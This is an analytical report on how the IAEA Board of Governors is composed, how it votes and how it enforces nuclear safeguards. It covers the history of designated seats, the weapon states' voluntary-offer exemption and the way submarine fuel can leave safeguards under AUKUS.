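# Great-power influence over the IAEA Board of Governors and the enforcement of nuclear safeguards

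## How the IAEA inspects states and reports violations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna with about 180 member states. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, inspections and monitoring. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the United Nations in 1953. It came into existence on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force (Mayhew, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, 2026).

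When IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its obligations, the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 governments, decides what to call the breach and whether to report it to the UN Security Council. Because these governments have allies and rivals, the accused state is likely to call the decision political. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran's mission used that word in September 2026. Such a complaint is hard to judge from the outcome alone, since two states may be treated differently because they signed different agreements, because they behaved differently, or because a powerful government wanted it. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the rules require and where they leave the Board a choice.

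### Who does what inside the agency

The IAEA Statute divides the agency's work among three organs. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each member one vote. The Conference elects part of the Board, approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, and may discuss anything within the agency's remit. It has only a small role in enforcement. Article V of the Statute requires it to approve the agency's reports to the United Nations, except reports of safeguards violations, which it therefore cannot stop or amend.

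That power lies with the Board. The outgoing Board designates 13 of its 35 members and the General Conference elects the other 22, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. The Board usually meets five times a year, approves every safeguards agreement and supervises how the staff carry it out. It formally answers to the General Conference, but Fyhr (2024), a Finnish nuclear counsellor in Vienna, argues in the legal study *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that the Board is by far the more important of the two in practice.

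The third organ, the Secretariat, consists of the agency's staff, including its inspectors. The Director General leads it for a four-year term. Article VII of the Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The same article places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board", so governments may direct the Director General only collectively, through the Board.

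### What each state has agreed to

A country accepts inspections by signing a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not simply by joining it. Under its Statute, the agency safeguards material and equipment it has supplied, and anything else only when a state or the parties to a supply deal ask it to. The agreement sets out the state's obligations, and whether the state has violated them depends on the agreement's terms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the two documents on which most of these agreements are based.

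Item-specific agreements are based on the older document, from the 1960s. They cover only named facilities or materials, typically a reactor that a foreign supplier sold on condition of inspection, its fuel, and the plutonium it produces. India, Israel and Pakistan have such agreements, and each can run an uninspected reactor without breaching any agreement.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, changed the rules for nearly all other states. Its parties without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards to verify this. Each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a model text from 1972. The agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which means uranium, thorium and plutonium anywhere under the state's control.

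Much of the work under a comprehensive agreement is accounting. The state divides its nuclear sites into accounting areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors audit the records, measure and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. For each area, they calculate how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. They aim to detect in good time if a significant quantity has been diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that the last phrase matters because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb.

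The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no such duty. They have signed voluntary offer agreements, under which each lists civil facilities that the IAEA may inspect.

A government can leave things out of the books that inspectors check. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite having a comprehensive agreement. After that discovery, and later trouble in North Korea, the Board approved a model additional protocol in May 1997, according to an IAEA account of the reform. A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where it has declared no nuclear material. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a comprehensive agreement already entitles the agency to check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.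 But the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the protocol is also in force. Adoption is voluntary. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization* (Thomas and White, 2026) reports that by 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements and 143 had a protocol in force.

### From a suspicion to the Security Council

Suppose inspectors take swabs in a warehouse and the laboratory finds particles of processed uranium, though the state never declared any there. The inspectors ask the state for an explanation, and often the matter ends there. Carlson mentions cases of undeclared material that the Secretariat settled without involving the Board. If the explanation is unconvincing, the procedure in Article XII.C of the Statute begins. Inspectors must tell the Director General about any violation they find, and the Director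 General must then pass their report on to the Board. The article gives the Director General no right to withhold a report, but someone in the Secretariat must still decide when an unanswered question has become non-compliance and how bluntly to say so.

The Board then debates the report, normally in private. The model agreement also bars the agency from publishing most of what its inspectors learn, so outsiders usually learn about the arguments and vote counts from diplomats. Any IAEA member, whether or not it sits on the Board, may put an item on the agenda. If the Board considers a step essential and urgent for verification, such as opening a site, it can order the state to take that step at once.

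The Board may then take three formal steps. It makes a non-compliance finding, and it calls on the state to "remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred". It also "shall report the non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council", as well as to the UN General Assembly, which is usually known as referral. The article *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* interprets the procedure as allowing the Board to take these steps one after another or all together.

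The IAEA's own penalties are mild. If a state does not correct a violation, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied through the agency. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote of the Conference. These penalties would have little effect on a government that built its programme by itself, so referral to the UN Security Council matters most. The Board reported six states to the Council between 1991 and 2011.

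Article XII.C uses "shall" to make each step a duty, but the Board still has a good deal of freedom, largely because "non-compliance" has no agreed definition. Carlson proposes to read it as a material breach, meaning a violation that defeats the purpose of the agreement, and counts both diversion and a refusal to cooperate. Almost any definition would cover a hidden enrichment plant. If inspectors found a few grams of undeclared material in a university laboratory, the Board would have to judge whether it was the start of a weapons programme or the work of a badly trained official. Carlson grants that vagueness helps the Board deal with complicated cases but thinks that inconsistent use of the term damages the system's credibility.

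Paragraph 19 of the model agreement widens the Board's options by letting it act when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This standard is much easier to meet than proof of diversion, and it puts pressure on the state to explain itself. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. If the Board remains unsatisfied, it "may make the reports provided for in paragraph C of Article XII".

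The Statute uses "shall" where the model agreement uses "may". Carlson denies that "may" makes referral optional. A review of the negotiations, written by US participants and checked by experts from other countries, indicates that the drafters chose "may" to confirm that the Board could report a state on strong suspicion alone. This is good evidence of intent, though a government could still argue from the wording alone that referral is optional. The dispute matters less than it seems because, even on Carlson's reading, the Board has to report non-compliance only after finding it, and a majority that does not want a referral can decline to make that finding.

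The Board can also delay reporting non-compliance, because Article XII.C sets no deadline for the report. The word "forthwith" in the article applies to the state's remedy. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and reported it fifteen months later, in a separate resolution. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the Board by the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, called reporting mandatory and listed the meetings at which the Board had postponed it. In June 2026, an IAEA (2026) resolution still left the "timing and content" of the report to be decided later.

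Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the Board can also take the milder step of notifying the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, which does not require a finding of non-compliance. The model agreement provides for arbitration of most disputes but expressly excludes the Board's findings under paragraph 19. To have a court review such a finding, a state would probably have to present its case as a dispute over the Statute, because Article XVII refers such disputes to the International Court of Justice.

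### How the Board votes

Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Article VI.E of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget and "a majority of those present and voting" for other questions. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* count only valid votes for or against, so a governor who abstains is "considered as not voting". A tie defeats the proposal.

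In November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Sixteen of the 35 members did not vote for it. Because abstentions are not counted, only 12 of the 22 remaining votes were needed, about a third of the Board. Abstaining therefore lowers the number of votes that a resolution's sponsors need, even though the government doing so may see it as neutral.

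The Board's written rules reserve a two-thirds majority for a short list of matters, including the budget, the appointment of the Director General and changes to the rules themselves. Non-compliance is not on the list, though the Board could add it by a simple majority. Some commentators give a different rule. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, says that a resolution needs the support of two-thirds of the 35-nation Board. That would be 24 votes, but the resolution the brief describes passed with 23. The totals of 23 to 3 and 19 to 3 would both satisfy a requirement of two-thirds of the votes cast, but the written rules set no such requirement for non-compliance. The mistake may come from the quorum, which is two-thirds of the Board, so 24 governors must be present, however they vote.

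For much of its history, the Board preferred not to vote. Diplomats call its habit of negotiating until nobody objects the "Vienna spirit". Fyhr observes that this habit has weakened in recent years and that votes have become more common. Negotiating by consensus favours a determined minority, because one objector can hold out for milder wording. Objectors lose that leverage once the sponsors are willing to call a vote, and even a very powerful state then has to find a majority.

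### The veto in New York

The UN Security Council has 15 members and, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions that bind every UN member state. Sanctions need nine votes and can be vetoed by any of the five permanent members, which are also the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A referral does not oblige the Council to act, and the Council can act without one because the UN Charter allows it to take up a threat to peace on its own initiative.

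A permanent member of the Security Council that is outvoted on the IAEA Board can therefore still protect a partner from sanctions, though not from the Board's finding. In September 2026, Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the Council and lost 23 to 3. Murphy reported the same day that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because both countries could veto it.

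## Who sits on the Board of Governors

A government that wants the Board to report a country to the Security Council, or to leave that country alone, has to win its members' votes. The 22 elected members serve two-year terms, and every region except North America has a share of these seats. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 members for one year at a time as the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", but it has chosen mostly the same ones for decades.

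### How twelve states wrote the formula

According to Fyhr, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who represented France on the Board from 1958 to 1980, remembered its composition as the most difficult question in the talks that created the IAEA. India and the Soviet Union wanted members from every part of the world. Industrial and developing countries both expected seats, but the Board had to be small enough to work.

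Mayhew reconstructed the bargaining from the agency's archives. The United States circulated a draft statute in 1955, and early the next year twelve states met to revise it: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The draft proposed a Board of 16, with ten seats for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical assistance and six for members elected by the General Conference. Israel, which was not one of the twelve, commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

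Several governments disliked the idea of seats held by right. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Egypt wanted any country that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto". Belgium argued that countries that mined uranium should have seats by right, because the agency could not exist without their ore. Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, which it then ruled.

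The twelve settled on 23 seats. The first Board, complete in October 1957, shows how the formula worked:

1. The five most advanced states in the world received seats: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.
2. The Statute divided the world into eight areas, and five of these had no state among the top five. The most advanced state in each of them joined the Board: Brazil for Latin America, South Africa for Africa and the Middle East, India for South Asia, Australia for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, and Japan for the Far East.
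3. Four other uranium producers (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal) shared two seats in rotation, starting with Czechoslovakia and Portugal. Sweden took a seat for a supplier of technical assistance.
4. The General Conference elected the last ten: Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea and Turkey.

Designated members therefore outnumbered elected ones by 13 to 10. Eleven of the twelve negotiating states received designated seats, and the Statute named the twelfth, Belgium, among the producers that would take turns on the Board. India was one of the eleven, despite its warning. When other countries tried to change the formula at the founding conference in 1956, the negotiators defended it together. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria moved to guarantee Africa and the Middle East a second elected seat but, according to South Africa's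 later account, lost on a tied vote.

### From 23 seats to 35

The Board has grown three times since 1957, and the General Conference approved a further enlargement in 1999 that has never taken effect.

| Year | Designated | Elected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 18 | 25 | 43 |

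A dispute over African representation led to the 1963 increase. According to South Africa's governor, the negotiators had reached an unwritten understanding that, of the three elected seats not assigned to any region, two would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. Morocco stood for one of these seats in 1957 and lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats and guaranteed Africa and the Middle East three seats in all. At the same session it again elected no African country, which India's governor called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, Ghana and Tunisia took part in the Board's meetings in 1962 without a vote.

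The Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". It suggested a more drastic change, dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states, but never formally proposed this and eventually accepted the smaller change.

The NPT prompted the next enlargement, because many of the states that would have to accept inspections under it wanted a larger say in the agency. A committee of the Board debated the enlargement in 1969, and by February 1970 it had eight rival plans to consider. During the 1969 debates, the United States said the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan argued that if any states were to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them, but few others agreed.

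In 1970, the General Conference adopted a Western-backed amendment by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The amendment took effect in 1973, abolishing the special seats for uranium producers and suppliers of assistance and raising the number of states designated as the most advanced in the world from five to nine. West Germany and Italy received designated seats. The Soviet bloc objected that Western Europe was gaining too many permanent places, but the amendment also added ten elected seats. Designated members, who had previously made up more than half of the Board, now held 12 of its 34 seats.

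Four years later Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats. Africa had 23 per cent of the agency's members (25 of 109) but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats, and the Middle East and South Asia had 15 per cent of the members but 10 per cent of the seats. The United States replied that technological advancement and financial support for the agency should count as well as geography. Niger called it absurd that regions with leading uranium producers could not make themselves heard, an argument close to Belgium's in 1956. The sponsors cut their request to two seats but still could not get agreement.

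China joined the IAEA in 1984. The Board recommended "unanimously and even without any discussion" another designated seat to make room for it, and the General Conference agreed the same year. China took its seat at once, although the amendment creating the seat did not enter into force until 1990.

The claims themselves partly explain the difference in treatment. China needed only one seat and qualified for it under the existing criterion, whereas the Board's Chair had reported in 1977 that some members feared an increase for Africa and Asia would lead every other region to ask for more seats. But this does not explain why the United States and Canada, which had insisted by 1981 that the Board did not need enlarging, accepted a 35th member, and China's importance surely helped. Canada then questioned whether the Board should reopen the matter of elected seats so soon after adding a designated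 one.

### Why the 1999 amendment is not in force

After another fifteen years of consultations, the General Conference approved an amendment on 1 October 1999 to expand the Board to 43 members. It will take effect only if two-thirds of the agency's members formally accept it and the Board adopts, and the General Conference confirms, a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas. Both bodies must approve the list by 90 per cent of the votes cast, so four Board members could defeat it if all 35 voted.

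The dispute over Israel's place explains much of this second condition. Kuwait wrote in 1998 on behalf of the Arab states that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia then proposed raising the threshold for the General Conference's approval from two-thirds to 90 per cent, and requiring consensus within an area before any later change that affected it. This gave the Arab states the safeguards they wanted, but allowed a small minority to delay the whole enlargement. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some said that even having a list would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

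The first condition is also far from fulfilled. By 2025, 68 states had accepted the amendment, but it needed 120. The threshold is two-thirds of the current membership, so it rises as states join. It rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, or by about four every three years. Only eight more states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, one a year, so at these rates the gap will never close.

Governments have little reason to ratify the amendment quickly. Some now consider it out of date, according to Mayhew. It also would not help a state that objects to designated seats, because it would raise those seats' share of the Board from 37 to 42 per cent.

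### States that belong to no region

Candidates for elected seats come from regional groups, whose members decide among themselves whose turn it is. No group has to admit an applicant, and the Secretariat cannot place a state in one, so a country that no group accepts cannot be a candidate. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such states. The General Conference responded by passing a resolution, by 99 votes to 2, that encouraged the groups to be flexible.

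Five of the 17 have since joined a group. The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan's Efforts to Promote the Principle* lists them as Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal. By Mayhew's count, 12 still had no group in September 2026: six Pacific states (Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu), four Central Asian states (Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan), Laos and Israel.

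Israel's exclusion is the most openly political. In 1996 Morocco's ambassador compared it with the African group's exclusion of South Africa during apartheid. The group had welcomed South Africa back afterwards, and the ambassador called this "a fine example" for Israel to follow. An informal paper from a group of states working on the problem later suggested placing Israel in Western Europe, but the idea has made no progress. Arab governments have thus been able to use regional membership to put pressure on a close ally of the United States, and American support has not been enough to overcome it.

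Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium, and Belgium's 1956 argument would have given it a seat by right. But in 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a regional group for thirty years. In 2025 it announced that it would stand for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. Delegates agreed at the General Conference that Kazakhstan would join the Far East group unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting. No member objected, and Kazakhstan became the group's eighth member on 21 November, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025).

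A Kazakh communication circulated by the IAEA suggests what had held up Kazakhstan's admission to the Far East group. China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam had sent written support, but South Korea supported admission only if it did not affect South Korea's own status on the Board. The Far East has one elected seat of its own and a share in another, so each new member lengthens the wait for a seat. China and Japan had less to lose by supporting Kazakhstan because they hold designated seats. Mongolia and Vietnam supported it even though they do have to wait.

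### Who holds the seats today

The General Conference fills half of the 22 elected seats each September. The present Board's elected members are those chosen in 2025 (IAEA, 2025) and 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026).

NTI lists the full Board for 2023–24 and the winners of the two elections before it. Removing those 22 winners leaves the 13 designated members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Apart from Argentina and Finland, these states are designated every year, so they don't appear among the winners of any election from 2020 to 2026.

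Other states take turns in the two remaining seats. Argentina won elections in 2020 and 2024 (IAEA, 2024), and Brazil in 2022 and 2026. While one served an elected term, the other could take Latin America's designated seat, as Argentina did in 2023–24 and Brazil in the next two years. The Statute bars elected members from immediate re-election, but this arrangement lets both countries stay on the Board. A Western European seat rotates among more countries. Finland received it in 2023, as its elected term ended, and Belgium held it a year later before winning election in 2025.

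On this pattern, the 35 seats since September 2026 are divided as follows:

| Area | Designated seats and usual holders | Elected members |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2: Canada, United States | none |
| Latin America | 1: Argentina or Brazil | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | 4: France, Germany, United Kingdom, one rotating | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | 1: Russia | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
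| Africa | 1: South Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1: India | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| Southeast Asia and the Pacific | 1: Australia | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | 2: China, Japan | Philippines |

It is hard to say whether these really are the "most advanced" states, because governments have never agreed on how to measure advancement. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of apportioning seats, including population, nuclear power, research capability and uranium production, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Experts in the 1990s largely agreed on criteria for designation but not on how to weight them. Australia sits as the leading state of its region although it has no nuclear power stations. Germany kept its seat after closing its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while South Korea, which has one of the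 world's largest reactor fleets, still has to win election to the Board.

The Board has also set technical standing aside when enough members wanted to. In 1977 it designated Egypt as the African member in place of South Africa. South Africa's nuclear industry was far ahead of Egypt's, but most of Africa refused to deal with its apartheid government. South Africa recovered the seat after apartheid ended. Russia has kept its seat despite invading Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's conduct unacceptable for a designated member but acknowledged that the decision rested on the Statute's technological criterion. South Africa's removal shows that a determined majority can override that criterion, but replacing Russia would be harder to justify on technical grounds because it is among the most advanced nuclear states in the world, not only in its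 region.

### How much power a designated seat gives

Defenders of the arrangement first cite expertise and continuity. India, by 1969 a long-standing designated member, spoke of the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". A government that is always on the Board can keep specialists in Vienna and draw on its experience of earlier cases. Goldschmidt served for 22 years, which would have been impossible in an elected seat. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average for their turn. Long experience gives permanent members influence over drafting and negotiation beyond their votes.

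They also argue that the agency needs money, material and cooperation from countries with large nuclear industries, which might give less to a body that could routinely outvote them. Belgium said in 1985 that no reform had any chance unless it preserved a "blocking third", however regrettable that might seem. On matters that need a two-thirds majority, such as appointing the Director General, the 13 designated members could together block a decision even if every elected member supported it.

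Iran has criticised the system since 2015, complaining of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states and of a General Conference subordinate to a body on which most countries could never sit. The first charge accurately describes the designated seats, although Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting a Board that has repeatedly ruled on its nuclear programme. The outgoing Board chooses who holds these seats, and eleven states have kept theirs without interruption in recent years. Governments that have no such dispute with the Board have made similar criticisms. In 1988 the Philippines argued that an agency open to all states could not justify different classes of membership. The United Kingdom answered Iran by defending the Board as the agency's highest policy-making body, and the United States pointed to the 1999 amendment as the proper way to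 change the Board's composition. The US answer is weak while the amendment has so little prospect of taking effect.

Permanent membership is still far from control of the Board. If every member votes, a resolution needs 18 votes, five more than the designated members have together. The designated members also split on the most contentious cases, since they include the United States and its allies as well as China and Russia. The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the four Western European states hold eight designated seats. They would need ten more votes to pass a resolution if nobody abstained, but only four more with as many abstentions as in the November 2025 vote on Iran. In September 2026, 23 members voted to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, so at most eleven of the 23 were designated members and at least twelve were states that the General Conference had elected.

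## Why the weapon states are exempt from full inspection

The five weapon states sit on the Board and judge whether other countries have complied with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which none of the five has to sign. This inequality comes from the NPT itself, so the Board has no power to end it.

### What the NPT asks of each side

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that first tested later, as India did in 1974, can join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

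The two groups also made different promises. The non-weapon states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors can test that by looking for missing or hidden material. The weapon states promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Counting the plutonium at a French power station would not show whether France was keeping either promise.

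Under Article III, the weapon states share one duty with every other party, which is not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons "for peaceful purposes" unless the material comes under safeguards. Their exemption covers only their own facilities. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022, is still subject to Ukraine's comprehensive agreement.

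### The complaint from West Germany, Japan and Italy

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty as co-chairs of a disarmament conference in Geneva. When they presented identical texts in August 1967, they left Article III blank because they could not agree on who should inspect whom. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany above all. West Germany, Italy and their partners already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, and wanted to keep them. The Soviet Union objected that this would leave allies inspecting one another.

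West Germany, Japan and Italy also objected on commercial grounds. They were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British firms. Under the treaty, foreign inspectors would enter their plants, study their records and perhaps learn their manufacturing secrets, while a reactor builder in Pittsburgh would not be inspected. The three governments could press their objection because the treaty would have failed in one of its main purposes if West Germany and Japan had refused to join.

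On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse for itself. Once safeguards applied under the Nonproliferation Treaty, it would let the IAEA inspect all US nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer within days, but the Soviet Union made none. In January 1968, Johnson welcomed a complete draft of the treaty that included "an agreed safeguards article" (*Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, 1968). That article bound only the states without nuclear weapons, so the American and British offers remained voluntary.

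The objectors won other concessions. Under Article III, safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technological development, and states may negotiate their agreements jointly, as the Euratom countries did. Even so, West Germany and Italy did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan waited until 1976. The voluntary offers gave their industries a promise that competitors would share the burden of inspection, but no relief from it. The value of that promise depended on how many American and British plants the IAEA would actually visit.

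### Five lists of facilities

Turning the first offers into working agreements took more than a decade. France, the Soviet Union and China later made their own offers.

| State | In force since | What the agreement opens to the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978; new agreement since the end of 2020, after it left Euratom | Civil nuclear material, with exclusions only for national security |
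| United States | 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1985 | Peaceful facilities that the government designates |
| China | 1989 | Peaceful facilities that the government designates |

The American and British agreements cover the whole civil nuclear industry except what the government excludes, while the French, Russian and Chinese agreements cover only what the government chooses to include. In all five countries, the IAEA can select what to inspect only from what the state has made available.

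The national security exclusion is wide because the government that invokes it also decides what it covers. Washington does not have to prove to the IAEA that a facility has military significance, and the agency cannot overrule it. The United States kept the same exclusion when it brought an additional protocol into force in 2009. A country with a comprehensive agreement may ask for inspections that protect its secrets, but it cannot withhold nuclear material from inspection on grounds of national security, except for certain military uses such as submarine fuel.

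All five states can also withdraw material from safeguards by following the procedures in their agreements. After a defence review in 1998, the United Kingdom said it would withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives and would publish the details, although its agreement did not require this.

The IAEA's yearly Safeguards Statement reflects these limits. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five weapon states had remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements" (quoted in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). This conclusion does not cover military material, or civil material at sites the agency did not select. By contrast, the agency's conclusion for Japan, which has a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, covers all nuclear material in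 the country.

The IAEA inspects far fewer facilities in the weapon states than elsewhere. It safeguards more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, but in recent years it has selected only around a dozen in the five weapon states. The United States has listed well over 200 facilities as eligible for inspection, and the agency has regularly inspected one of them, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In Japan, it must cover every power reactor, research reactor, fuel plant and store, as well as the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which is designed to separate plutonium from spent fuel. This is enough work that the agency keeps one of its two regional safeguards offices in Tokyo; the other is in Toronto, also in a country without nuclear weapons.

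### What inspecting the weapon states would achieve

The first argument for the exemption is that nuclear material missing from a weapon state's civil stores would not show a breach of the NPT. If the IAEA discovered that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had disappeared from a civil store in Japan, it would be an emergency, since the agency estimates that this amount could make one nuclear weapon. The same discovery in the United States, which already has thousands of weapons and may lawfully make more, would reveal a failure of bookkeeping or security.

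Full inspection would also be expensive. The five states operate more than half of the world's power reactors, and all of them have enrichment plants. The IAEA would need far more inspectors and money to inspect their civil industries as it inspects Japan's, or would have to take them away from countries where a diversion would violate the treaty. Selecting only a few sites for inspection is a reasonable use of its limited budget.

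Inspecting only a few sites in the weapon states limits wasted effort, but it still treats American and Japanese plants unequally. Johnson's offer was meant to show Japanese and German companies that their American rivals would carry a similar burden, yet only one of the 200 sites on the American list is regularly inspected. The commercial harm has probably been smaller than the objectors feared, since Japan and West Germany both became major nuclear suppliers under full inspection. In France, Euratom inspects civil material anyway, as it did in the United Kingdom until the end of 2020.

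A more serious objection is that, without full inspections, other countries cannot check how much plutonium and enriched uranium the weapon states hold, or whether a civil plant is supplying a weapons programme. The Watts Bar civil power reactor in Tennessee has produced tritium for US nuclear weapons since 2003. China stopped publishing yearly figures for its civil plutonium after reporting its stocks for the end of 2016, and US officials have worried that its new fast reactors could produce plutonium for weapons. Neither the tritium production nor the end of China's reporting violates the NPT.

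More inspections of civil plants would not settle these questions unless the weapon states also gave up the right to withdraw material and to exclude military sites. The objection to their exemption is therefore really an objection to the NPT, which allows five states to hold nuclear weapons while obliging them to negotiate on disarmament. If they ever agreed to give up their weapons or to stop producing material for them, inspectors would need the records that the present system does not give them.

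The Board cannot find a weapon state in non-compliance for using its own material in weapons, because the state has no legal obligation to refrain from doing so. Differences in legal obligations fully explain this unequal enforcement, and no government had to pressure the Board to produce it. Powerful states secured their advantage earlier, when two of them drafted the treaty.

### How submarine fuel can leave safeguards

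The same negotiations left an opening for states without nuclear weapons. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official who has become a persistent critic of the agency's approach to submarines, writes that Italy and West Germany did the most to limit inspections to "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor serves a military purpose but is not an explosive, so the treaty neither forbids it nor requires inspectors to follow its fuel. The two countries then helped write a procedure for such cases into the model safeguards agreement between 1970 and 1972.

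Paragraph 14 sets out the procedure for using safeguarded material in a permitted military activity. A government must first tell the IAEA what the activity is and confirm that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes and will not use it in nuclear explosives. It then negotiates an arrangement with the agency that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time, it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

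The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. Its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the agency can negotiate how it will keep track of the fuel but has no right to decide whether a country should have the submarine.

No country has yet put such an arrangement into practice. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but later dropped the idea. Rauf (2024) notes in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* that Canada's plan is the Secretariat's only earlier experience with the paragraph and that it never produced an arrangement for the Board to consider.

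### AUKUS and weapon-grade fuel

Australia revived the question in September 2021, when it told the IAEA that it would acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United Kingdom and the United States under the AUKUS partnership. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will use weapon-grade uranium. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, puts the enrichment at 93 to 97.3 per cent and expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes together to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. A thousand kilograms of weapon-grade uranium is enough for 40 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

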